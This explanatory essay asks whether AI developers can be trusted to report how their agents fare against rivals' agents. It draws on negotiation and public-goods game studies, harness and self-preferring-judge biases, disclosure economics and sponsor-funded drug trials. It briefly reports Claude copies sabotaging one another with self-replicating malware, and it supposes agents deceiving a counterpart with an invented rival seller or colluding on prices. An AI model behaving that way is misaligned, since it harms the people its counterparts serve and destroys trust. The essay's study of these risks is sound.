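# Can an AI developer be trusted to report how its agents fare against rivals' agents?

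## What is the argument for leaving these comparisons to a neutral third party?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to reach a goal. Developers, the companies that train and sell these models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. As people and firms start using agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them, agents built on one developer's model will increasingly deal with agents built on another's. Someone has to study which agents come out ahead and whether they cheat, collude or destroy something both sides need. Developers have the money and skill to run such studies, but the worry is that they also have a stake in the results.

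Suppose company A's agent is buying a used bicycle for a customer, and company B's agent is selling it. The seller will accept no less than £300 and the buyer will pay no more than £500, so there is £200 to divide. The agents settle on £340, and company A publishes a report saying that its agent captured 80% of the available gain. That may be true, but A also picked the bicycle, set the two limits, wrote both agents' instructions, chose which version of B's model to use and decided that its own agent would be the buyer. If A also ran the sale with the roles swapped and its agent did worse, readers of the report would have no way to know.

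### Why anyone needs to test the agents together

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an agent as a model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. The model itself only produces outputs such as text. The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits, turns that text into actions such as sending a message or placing a bid. (Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold".) A better harness gets more out of the same model, so a contest between two companies' agents also tests their harnesses, even if this is unintended.

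There have been few cross-developer experiments, in which agents built on different companies' models interact. According to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), most studies of how agents behave in groups run every agent on the same base model. Practical use is also at an early stage. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found few organisations deliberately connecting agents to one another, though consumers' agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

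On the evidence so far, testing models separately mostly doesn't show how they will behave when mixed. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran both kinds of test on five models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep whatever they held back. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with some probability, which the researchers varied from zero to certainty. To split the target evenly, each player would give 2 units per round, or 20 over the game.

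Four of the five models gave roughly that much at every positive level of risk, and four of the five gave even when the risk was zero and giving could only reduce what they kept. A group of six copies of such a model looks cooperative whether the model is responding to the stakes or just repeating an even split. The difference starts to matter when another model joins. If one player gives nothing in the last round, a group of exact even-splitters falls short at 118. At a 90% risk, each of the other five can then expect to keep 2 units on average instead of 20. Huynh and colleagues found that a single last-round shortfall often made such groups fail, while groups that had given more than necessary could still succeed. Games among copies of one model would not have revealed which groups were fragile.

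Other work supports the same conclusion, though not all of it strongly. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) compared the same seven agents alone and together. Only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the coded behaviours (agreeing, taking the lead, small talk and so on) when each agent ran alone, compared with 64.3% in the group. Some of that gap is to be expected, because an agent running alone has no other agent to agree with. More usefully, the paper also found that groups of different models behaved differently from groups built on a single model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found that a model can rank high on standard tests and still produce strategies that destabilise cooperation when many such agents interact.

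Group behaviour can be predicted to some extent, though. *Physics of Agents* (2026) studied a network of 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and used simple fitted rules about how agents influence one another to predict each agent's next answer. The predictions were about 80% accurate, on a measure that stops a popular answer from inflating the score. But because the rules describe interaction, nobody could have found them by testing one model alone. They look like a way to learn more from group experiments, and perhaps to run fewer of them.

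### Who could run the experiment

Whoever reports a result has a conflict of interest if they gain or lose depending on what the result is. The conflict comes from their position, so a judge who owns shares in one of the parties has one even if her ruling is flawless. People can want another judge without accusing her of anything.

Company A could run the bicycle experiment itself. It has a stake in how its own agent performs, and it knows best how to set that agent up. It knows B's agent only from the outside, so even an honest A may run B's agent badly. Company B could run the experiment instead, but it would have a stake in its own agent's performance, as would any developer comparing its agent with a rival's. Having both companies run it has some merit, because readers can give some weight to whatever the two opposed reports agree on.

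A or B could also pay an outsider, such as a testing firm. The outsider has no agent in the comparison, but it would presumably like to keep its client. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) raises this problem for safety tests. Developers may prefer to work with third parties whose tests are easier, and some financial auditors seem to have been lenient for a similar reason. Finally, an outsider whom neither company pays, such as a university group, a charity or a government body, could run the experiment. Its stake in the result is probably the smallest, but it isn't zero, because researchers want findings they can publish and may like one lab more than another.

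Both kinds of outsider are third parties, meaning they neither developed a tested model nor compete with its developer. They can still be more or less neutral, depending on how much of a stake they have in which developer's agent does better.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for a neutral third party goes like this:

1. A developer gains when a published comparison favours its own agent.
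2. Whoever runs the comparison has discretion over how to design it and what to publish.
3. Readers cannot see how the investigator used that discretion.
4. A neutral third party lacks the developer's motive.
5. So, other things equal, the third party's report deserves more belief.

A report deserves more belief when it is good evidence for its claim, meaning that readers would be much less likely to see the report if the claim were false. Suppose company A would publish a win but not a loss, and could rerun the sale until it had a win. Readers would then see the same report whether A's agent bargains well or badly, so they should learn nothing from it, even if every sentence in it were true.

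The first four claims are all at least partly empirical, and some are much safer than others.

Developers generally gain from good results, but it is hard to say how much. Few customers will choose a model because of one bicycle sale. A developer's interests can also conflict, since it has a reason to make its agents look harmless if it fears regulation and formidable if it is raising money. This is worse for readers than a steady bias, which they could at least try to correct for.

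Every experimenter has some discretion, and the pool game suggests that it can change the results a great deal. Huynh and colleagues prove that whoever gives less has the higher expected payoff at a given table, unless catastrophe is certain, because all players there face the same pool and the same lottery. At the table where the pool stopped at 118 and the risk was 90%, the agent that held back can expect 2.2 units and the others 2. Its developer could truthfully report that the agent out-earned everyone else at the table, while a rival could truthfully report that the agent cut everyone's expected payoff from 20 units to about 2.

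Population size also affected the results. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents tended to copy higher earners. In a population of just one table, this process favoured the model that gave least. In a larger, randomly mixed population, it favoured an exact even-splitter at moderate and high risk. A developer that could choose the population size after seeing the data could therefore influence which model looked best. Wording mattered too, since telling players that only their own payoff counted reduced most models' giving at zero risk, while neutral wording did not.

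Whether readers can see how an investigator used its discretion depends on what the investigator discloses. Huynh and colleagues supply every prompt word for word and list the number of games in each design, 3,950 in all, so a reader can check a good deal. A developer could do the same. The argument for a neutral third party probably depends most on readers being unable to see how the investigator used its discretion. If they could see every choice and every run, the investigator's motive and identity would matter much less.

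Some third parties have a motive to skew the comparison, so readers have to check each one.

The list is also missing a step. The conclusion follows only if a developer's motive distorts results more than a third party's handicaps do. Company A's engineers know how to get the best results from A's agent, while an academic with an ordinary customer account may not. An unbiased report on a badly run experiment isn't worth much, so the conclusion needs the qualifier "other things equal".

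The same reasoning favours the developer when the news is bad. If a company reports that its own agents misbehaved, its commercial motive mostly works against the report, and readers have more reason to believe it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is an example. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions for rewriting one piece of software, and the copies began to sabotage one another, with increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. No marketing department would have picked that result. (Even so, the news was not all bad for the company: Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, ended 98% of its runs in a truce.)

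### Where the advice to outside researchers comes from

One reason for telling outside researchers to work on interactions between agents is that developers would otherwise leave the work undone. This reason has little to do with bias.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted each paper into one category. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, which covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

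Because companies keep some research private, the three reviewers also asked how each kind of work would benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Multi-agent safety did poorly on the first two. When several companies' systems fail together, it may be less obvious whom to blame than when one system fails, which also makes it harder to write rules. Multi-agent safety did better on usefulness, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. Work across developers might also raise antitrust concerns, it takes more coordination, and researchers may hesitate to discuss trade secrets with a competitor. These obstacles can be overcome, since companies already cooperate on standards, for instance, but together they make the work easy to put off.

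The review ended with three areas that had few or no papers and where the reviewers did not expect companies' incentives to grow much stronger. These were multi-agent safety, "model organisms of misalignment" (AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so they can study them), and safety by design (the search for kinds of AI that are inherently safer). Delaney and colleagues thought all three might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

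The count of zero for multi-agent safety was always a bit misleading. The search missed DeepMind's work on Melting Pot, a suite of tests for cooperation between agents, and other related work for mundane reasons, such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right keywords. The forecast is also out of date, because developers have since published some multi-agent safety research, including the Claude experiments of August 2026.

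However, those experiments used only Claude models, and Anthropic says that agents in real use "presumably, won't all be Claudes". Developers also do little testing of group behaviour when they release a model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The exceptions were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. The argument from neglect therefore still has some force, mostly for experiments that mix models from different companies.

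Credibility would be a reason to use a neutral third party even if labs stopped neglecting these comparisons. If every lab published a monthly league table of agents, a government checking a lab's claims, or a firm choosing an agent to negotiate for it, would still want figures from someone who doesn't sell one. Outsiders can apply the same test to every lab and publish results that a lab dislikes, at least to the extent that they don't depend on the labs for access to models. The 2024 review makes a similar argument about safety tests, which developers may want to design to their own advantage. Sometimes that is harmless, as when a test accounts for technical details that outsiders can't see, but sometimes it produces a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggested that governments and philanthropists support such testing however much of it companies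 were already doing.

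## How could a developer's interest change what it reports?

Company A can make its agent look good in the bicycle sale by picking a favourable setup. This is much safer than lying, which a rival or a disgruntled employee might expose. The people who pick the setup may not notice that they are favouring their own agent, because most choices in such an experiment have several defensible answers.

### Choosing and equipping the agents

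Company A first chooses which models to compare. It could compare the model it released last week with the version of B's model that most customers use, which might be six months old. It also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. A could run its own model at the highest setting and leave B's at the default. Both choices can be justified (customers do use defaults), but both help A.

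The choice of harness gives A more room to influence its score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding agents, where it scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the leaderboard of a related test, SWE-bench. Scores for the same model in different harnesses spanned a median of 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points for the same harness with different models. Some of this spread comes from teams putting in different amounts of work, and some from chance or unrecorded changes, since even repeat submissions of the same model and harness spanned a median of 5.4 points.

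Other evidence suggests that harnesses matter less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, to measure how much scores vary anyway. On the larger of its two task sets, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses on a single model were within 5 points. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The most realistic danger for B's agent is probably that A's engineers will stop improving its setup once it runs, which could lower its score without any sabotage.

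A harness often raises some models' scores more than others', which matters more for a comparison between companies than how much it raises scores overall. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, though the low figure is very uncertain. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. So if A develops a harness around its own model and uses it for both agents, B's agent may be at a disadvantage even though A can truthfully claim to have treated both identically.

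The choice of prompt can also change the gap between agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied only the strategy that agents followed in a customer-service test. GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 tasks with one strategy and 6 with another, and a strategy that uses worked examples tripled the gap between two Claude models. With so few tasks, chance alone could move a score by about two, so the exact sizes of these changes don't mean much. Still, a developer that tried four strategies could have chosen which gap to report.

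### Choosing the contest

Whether the buyer or the seller has the advantage depends on the game. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, 12 of 13 models captured more of the available gain as sellers than as buyers. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers won 53.5% of 1,737 games and sellers 41.0%, with the rest drawn. Company A could learn which role to take by running a few pilot games.

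The opening offer can matter too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and that the average price fell when the buyer made the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found little difference in how often agents reached agreement (98.4% of the time when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did) or how long they took (about three rounds either way). These figures measure how well the two agents did together, so the order of offers could still have changed which of them got more.

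Then A has to choose opponents. An agent that makes extreme demands may do very well against agents that give in and badly against agents that walk away, so its average depends on how many of each it meets. In the last section's pool game, changing the population size was enough to change which model did best. The choice of model for other roles in a test can matter too. The customer-service test above used a Claude model to play the customer and also tested that model as an agent, which the paper discloses.

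A developer may have more discretion over the scoring rule than over any other part of the contest. In *TERMS-Bench*, the GLM 5.1 model closed every deal that could benefit both sides when it was buying but only 90.2% when it was selling, where it held out for better prices. Its developer would rather report the gain per completed deal, while a rival would rather report the share of deals lost. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* realised about 95% of the possible joint gain when delay was ignored, but only about 66% when the researchers counted delay as a loss. Both figures are correct, but a company would want to count delay only if its agent was quick.

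### Running it until it looks good

Suppose A's and B's agents are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of winning any game. Company A tries ten configurations, such as different combinations of prompt, harness and role, and plays 100 games in each. The win rate in a single configuration has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is roughly how far chance will typically move it from 50%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so A can expect its best configuration to show a win rate of about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. In roughly a quarter of such studies, at least one configuration will reach 60%.

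If A reran its best configuration from scratch, it would get about 50%. Playing more games also helps. With 1,000 per configuration, the expected best result falls to about 52.4%.

But neither remedy works when the configurations really differ, and the evidence on harnesses and roles suggests that they often do. Suppose the two agents are equal on average, but the true win rate of A's agent varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten configurations would then have a true win rate of about 57.7%, and anyone who repeated the test with that configuration would confirm it. The report would be misleading only because it presents one configuration as if it were typical.

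A can get a similar benefit by choosing when to stop. If the two agents are equally good, A's agent will finish a fixed run of 100 games at least ten wins ahead about 18% of the time. If A checks the score after every game and stops as soon as its agent is ten wins ahead, it will get that lead within 100 games about 32% of the time.

### Using one's own model as the judge

Whether an agent misled its counterpart, or was honest about why it backed out, is a matter of interpretation, unlike the price it agreed to. Having people read thousands of transcripts is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another AI model as the judge, and a developer will naturally choose its own.

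Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether AI models favour their own answers when they act as judges, although with medical answers instead of negotiations. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. A model might rank its own answer first because the answer is good, so the researchers compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

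Using a sibling model as the judge may not solve the problem. Judges in the medical study ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect by never letting a judge see its own output. Across 9,312 judgments by models from four older open-weight families (models that anyone can download), an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the others. The increase ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

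Earlier results vary more. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for quality, but almost none in some weaker Claude models and a negative bias in a small Llama model. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from -38% to +90% on one dataset. Not every model favours itself, so a developer would have to test its own judge to know whether it does.

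The developer of a strong model can fairly say that its judge favors the model's answers partly because they are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put it first by a wide margin, and its bias on the fairer measure was less than one place. Awuni and colleagues found that the simplest measure of family preference mostly tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95, but that the preference remained after correcting for quality.

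Hiding the authors' names from the judges does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges probably respond to familiar style. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and that adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect. They also found that the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, so the order of presentation is also worth checking.

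It is unclear how much of this applies to agents' transcripts. In simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the average self-preference was only about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Physicians had also not finished checking the medical answers, so some judges may have been right about their own work and the other judges wrong. But the bias doesn't have to be deliberate. A scrupulous developer that used its own model to judge a close contest could well publish a biased result and believe it.

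### What silence should tell a reader

After the measurements are done, a developer can still choose wording that makes a result sound more general than it is. If the best of ten configurations gave A's agent 58 wins in 100 games, A can write that its agent "wins up to 58% of negotiations". This is true, but most people will read it as a claim about negotiations in general. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lower projected lifetime cost. A careful customer would ask which furnaces and which costs the salesman left off the chart.

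The last choice is whether to publish at all. Suppose A runs a comparison half the time, half of its comparisons turn out unfavourable, and A publishes only the favourable ones. A then has an unfavourable study 25% of the time, a favourable one 25% of the time, and no study the other 50%. It publishes only in the second case, so it is silent 75% of the time. If A says nothing, a reader should raise the chance that it is hiding an unfavourable study from 25% to 25/75, or 33%.

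That is a small rise for such a biased policy. The reader probably cares more about whether A's agent is actually worse than B's. If the study always gives the right answer, and A's decision to run it doesn't depend on how good the agent is, silence raises the chance that A's agent is worse from 50% to 67%, because a worse agent always leads to silence and a better one does so only half the time. This is more informative but still far from conclusive.

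Economic theory once suggested that silence should be much more damning. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) sets out the argument, which Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Imagine five developers who have privately run the same test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers can verify any published score, and publishing costs nothing. If all five keep quiet, readers will expect each to have scored 50, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing. Readers then expect an average of 40 from the silent four, so the developer with 70 publishes too. Expectations for the rest fall to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, and then to 20, so the developer with 30 does the same. Only the developer with 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI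 agents, developers' self-interest would be enough to reveal bad results, and the case for a neutral third party would be much weaker.

The argument holds only if readers know that the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would move their firm's share price without helping its competitors. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. In the example above, company A can hide an unfavourable result because half of the time it runs no study. If readers knew that A always ran one, they could conclude from its silence that the result was unfavourable. If A ran one 90% of the time, silence would raise the chance of a hidden unfavourable result from 45% to 82%. If A ran one 10% of the time, silence would raise it only from 5% to 5.3%.

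Perhaps readers should assume something near the top of that range, since AI developers presumably test their models against rivals' all the time. But outsiders have much less idea whether A ever ran this particular negotiation with the roles swapped, and A could always choose not to run it. A duty to publish could even encourage that choice. Dranove and Jin describe models in which mandatory disclosure leads sellers to gather less information, and they suggest that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects for this reason.

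Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI developers' reports rarely get such feedback, because unpublished results usually stay unpublished.

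It matters who is reporting when readers can't infer from silence what was withheld. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a model of disclosure in which a reader can choose between senders who are more or less loyal to the reader's interests. If the reader takes silence to mean the most extreme possible news, the choice of sender makes no difference. Otherwise, the reader strictly prefers the more loyal sender. This is close to the argument for a neutral third party, but it holds only where unravelling fails.

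### Could rivals keep each other honest?

So far company B has done nothing, which is unrealistic. If A publishes a flattering result, B has good reason to look for the games that A left out. Courts rely on a similar incentive when they hear a lawyer for each side. If this rivalry is enough to expose selective reporting, no neutral party is needed.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, investigated when competition between biased sources leads readers to the truth. They assumed that the sources provide verifiable information. A strategically sophisticated reader who knows the relevant variables and the source's preferences may not need competition, because suspicion of a single source can be enough. For readers who lack that sophistication or that knowledge, competition isn't generally sufficient. But if the sources' interests are sufficiently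 opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for both. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the underlying condition is that some source must want the truth known, whatever it is.

The bicycle sale seems to meet this condition. The agents divide a fixed £200, so any result that makes A's agent look bad makes B's look good. If A hides the games its agent lost as seller, B would want to publish them.

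If a result embarrasses both companies, neither A nor B wants it known. Suppose their agents sell bicycles in the same market and quietly keep prices high at their customers' expense. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. All manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for the whole industry. Findings about agents colluding or ruining a shared resource probably belong in this category, and they are some of the main reasons to run cross-developer experiments.

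B also needs evidence. It can buy access to A's released models and run its own games, but it can't see A's unpublished runs or test models that A hasn't released. If B is a large lab, it could probably still gather enough evidence to embarrass A, but a small lab might not be able to afford to.

A reader who hears from both companies still has to be able to check what they say. According to Vaccari (2023), a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed opponents when misreporting would do them more harm than good. Otherwise, they convey only part of what they know. Fabrication may well be too risky for a large AI company, but it can easily choose which true results to report. If A truthfully reports that its agent captured 80% of the gain and B truthfully reports a setup in which the same agent captured 35%, a reader learns that the setup matters a lot. That is much better than having A's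 report alone, but the reader still doesn't know which figure to expect from an ordinary sale. A similar situation arose when makers of antipsychotic drugs each sponsored trials against the others' products.

Finally, B has to be willing to expose A, and it may prefer a truce. Suppose that when one company publishes an embarrassing study of the other, the publisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. If A publishes and B answers in kind, each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, worse than if both had stayed quiet. They don't need to agree to a truce, because each only has to expect the other to retaliate. Dranove and Jin also describe a model in which two competing firms may both stay silent about quality even though disclosure is free, because clearer information would intensify price competition. A third company, particularly a newcomer with little reputation to lose, might break such a truce, but it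 would bear all the cost of exposing A and share the benefit with B and everyone else.

How the exchange takes place may also matter. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies ways of consulting informed people who might collude. It finds that consulting parties with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. A published comparison followed by the rival's published reply would closely resemble this. But unlike a manager, who can insist on consulting both sides, readers of A's report cannot make B respond.

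The objection seems strong when a contest between large, hostile developers has a clear winner, and weak when a finding makes the whole industry look bad. It is also a reason for readers to welcome more reports by developers about each other, even if they trust no single one.

### When the developer's interest points the other way

A's report might also be too kind to B, although the discussion so far assumes that A wants its own agent to look good and B's to look bad. People often hold back criticism. Dranove and Jin cite research on the auction site eBay, where only half of buyers left feedback on sellers and less than 1% of that feedback was negative. Researchers attributed the lack of complaints to buyers wanting to be nice and fearing that sellers would retaliate. Staff at AI companies may be similarly reluctant to criticize a competitor where they have former colleagues or might want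 to work one day. A might also expect readers to dismiss its criticism of B as self-serving, and so see little point in publishing it. For either reason, A might leave out a finding that B's agent cheated.

A company that is raising money may benefit even from bad news about its own agent, so readers can't always take such news at face value. A report that the agent forgot what it was selling is easy to believe because that failure wouldn't attract investors, but a report that it deceived every opponent is harder to judge because it could also make the agent look powerful to them.

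An agent can win by behaving badly. If A's agent buys the bicycle for £310 after inventing a second seller with a lower price, it captures 95% of the available gain by the usual score, but by any reasonable standard it has also cheated B's customer. A's own customer may be delighted, at least until a similar agent negotiates against them. Much the same problem arises in judging the player that held back in the pool game. Whether a result is "favourable" therefore depends on whether someone counts a low price, an honest negotiation or a good joint outcome as success.

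The unravelling argument has a further problem because it assumes a single scale of quality, while a developer can choose which of several measures to report. If A measures five things, and each has an independent 50% chance of coming out well, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A can then report that one and omit the rest. If the report gives many win rates but no figure for false statements, a reader has some reason to suspect that the missing figure is bad, but how much reason depends on whether A ever measured it.

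## What did drug trials paid for by one competitor show?

Drug companies have tested their products against rivals' for decades. In a head-to-head trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two active drugs, rather than to a drug or a placebo. The sponsor, which pays for the trial, often makes one of the two drugs, so it is in much the same position as company A in the bicycle sale. Because different sponsors have often tested the same pair of drugs, outsiders can check whether the winner depends on who paid.

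### When both companies win

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. Drug companies had helped pay for 33 of the 42 reports it found in journals and conference proceedings. The main analysis excluded three of those 33, two because they had no abstract and one because the company had no say in collecting or reporting the data.

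In the other 30 abstracts, they replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who didn't know who had paid for each trial then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians always agreed on which drug that was. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed ones. If sponsors' drugs had an even chance in each trial, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a million.

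The scale had no neutral point, though. A score of 4 meant the drugs were about equal but the sponsor's was a success because of minor advantages, while a 3 meant they were about equal but the sponsor's was a disappointment. A sponsor could therefore be credited with a win by describing a tie favorably. The 90% is a good measure of what a busy doctor would take away from the abstracts, but not of how often the sponsor's drug worked better.

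The best-known comparison was between olanzapine, which Eli Lilly sells as Zyprexa, and risperidone, which Janssen sells as Risperdal. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, all five trials that Lilly funded favoured olanzapine, and three of the four that Janssen funded favoured risperidone. Added together, the trials favoured olanzapine by six to three, but that total depends on how many trials each company funded. If Janssen had funded ten and won the same share, the totals would have been level.

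The two companies did police each other, as the last section suggested rivals might. Lilly's first trial comparing Zyprexa with Janssen's Risperdal lasted 28 weeks and involved 339 patients, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lilly's Zyprexa more effective than Risperdal*. Janssen responded to the early results by announcing its own trial, as Pink Sheet's *Janssen will conduct Risperdal-Zyprexa comparative trial in response to Lilly study* reported, and the companies' researchers later disputed the methods in print. The dispute exposed some weaknesses in Lilly's trial but didn't establish which drug a psychiatrist should prescribe.

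The data from these trials differed less than the abstracts did. The two drugs differed on only 4 of 25 measures of efficacy in one Lilly trial, and on only 4 of 37 in one Janssen trial. Yet each abstract emphasised the greater efficacy of the sponsor's own drug. At least some of the reversal probably came from what the writers chose to put in the abstract.

### How a sponsor could tilt a trial

Two members of the research team also read the full reports, looking for anything that could have helped the sponsor. They knew who the sponsors were, so they may have been quicker to see a problem where they expected one.

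The clearest examples involved doses. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement-related side effects without extra benefit. Janssen, its maker, used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Competitors consistently used more in theirs, in some cases allowing up to 12 mg. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often capped its dose at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

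Lilly's researchers responded to this criticism by pointing out that their range of 4 to 12 mg was on risperidone's official US label, and that their patients' average dose of 7.2 mg was similar to the doses in trials that had helped to establish the drug, Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* reports. That average also falls within the range that the later research favoured. But many patients could still have taken too much, and doctors couldn't go below 4 mg when a patient had side effects. Heres and colleagues suggested asking the competitor to propose the dose for its own drug, since the manufacturer knows it best.

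How quickly doctors raise the dose can also affect the result. They have to increase risperidone gradually, but olanzapine doesn't need this, so olanzapine may have an advantage in a short trial. Raising the risperidone dose faster isn't obviously fairer, because that can cause side effects.

The choice of patients could also favor the newer drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when trials first compared several newer drugs with it. Some patients had presumably already tried it without success, and enrolling them would put risperidone at a disadvantage. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded such patients.

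A sponsor can also set itself an easier target. Proving that a drug is better than a competitor's usually takes a large trial. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that the drug isn't worse by more than a margin the sponsor picks. In two of the trials, the sponsor's drug could pass with just over 60% of the competitor's effect. If the competitor's drug reduced symptom scores by 20 points, the sponsor could claim equivalence as long as the trial ruled out that its own drug reduced them by less than about 12.

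Researchers make more choices after the trial has ended. Many patients drop out, and researchers can either analyse only those who remain or carry forward the last score of those who left. In one case, carrying scores forward showed no significant difference, and the report described in detail the analysis of only the patients who remained. Some reports gave unfavourable findings one short sentence or left them out. Companies also presented posters on a single trial under different lead authors, which could make it look like several independent studies.

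Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems were subtle. They did not accuse sponsors of trying to mislead anyone, and they said that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether that feature had changed the result. They also thought that company trials were often better run than independent ones. In the nine trials without company money, the groups ranged from 9 to 113 patients, and many independent trials are too small to detect a difference. The qualifier "other things equal" was meant to cover cases like these, where a neutral investigator runs a weak study.

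### Statins and the wider record

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol. They collected 192 published trials that compared a statin with another drug. They called the newer statin the "test drug", or the only statin if the other drug wasn't one. Among the 95 trials that companies funded, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher if its own maker had paid, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher.

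Suppose the test drug won 20% of the trials that other companies funded. If its odds of winning were 20 times as high in its own maker's trials, it would win about 83% of them. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 93, but even the low end would raise the drug's win rate from 20% to 52%.

The same researchers found no significant difference between company-funded trials as a whole and other trials. Each company's trials favour its own drug, so the biases can largely cancel when the trials are pooled. Someone who averaged every AI developer's reports and compared them with academic work might likewise find no bias, even if every developer favoured its own agent.

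Bero and colleagues also found that trials with adequate blinding, in which patients and researchers don't know who is taking which drug, were less likely to favour the test drug. Of the 192 trials, 189 measured only stand-ins such as cholesterol levels, rather than heart attacks, strokes or deaths. A company can win on such a measure without showing that patients are better off.

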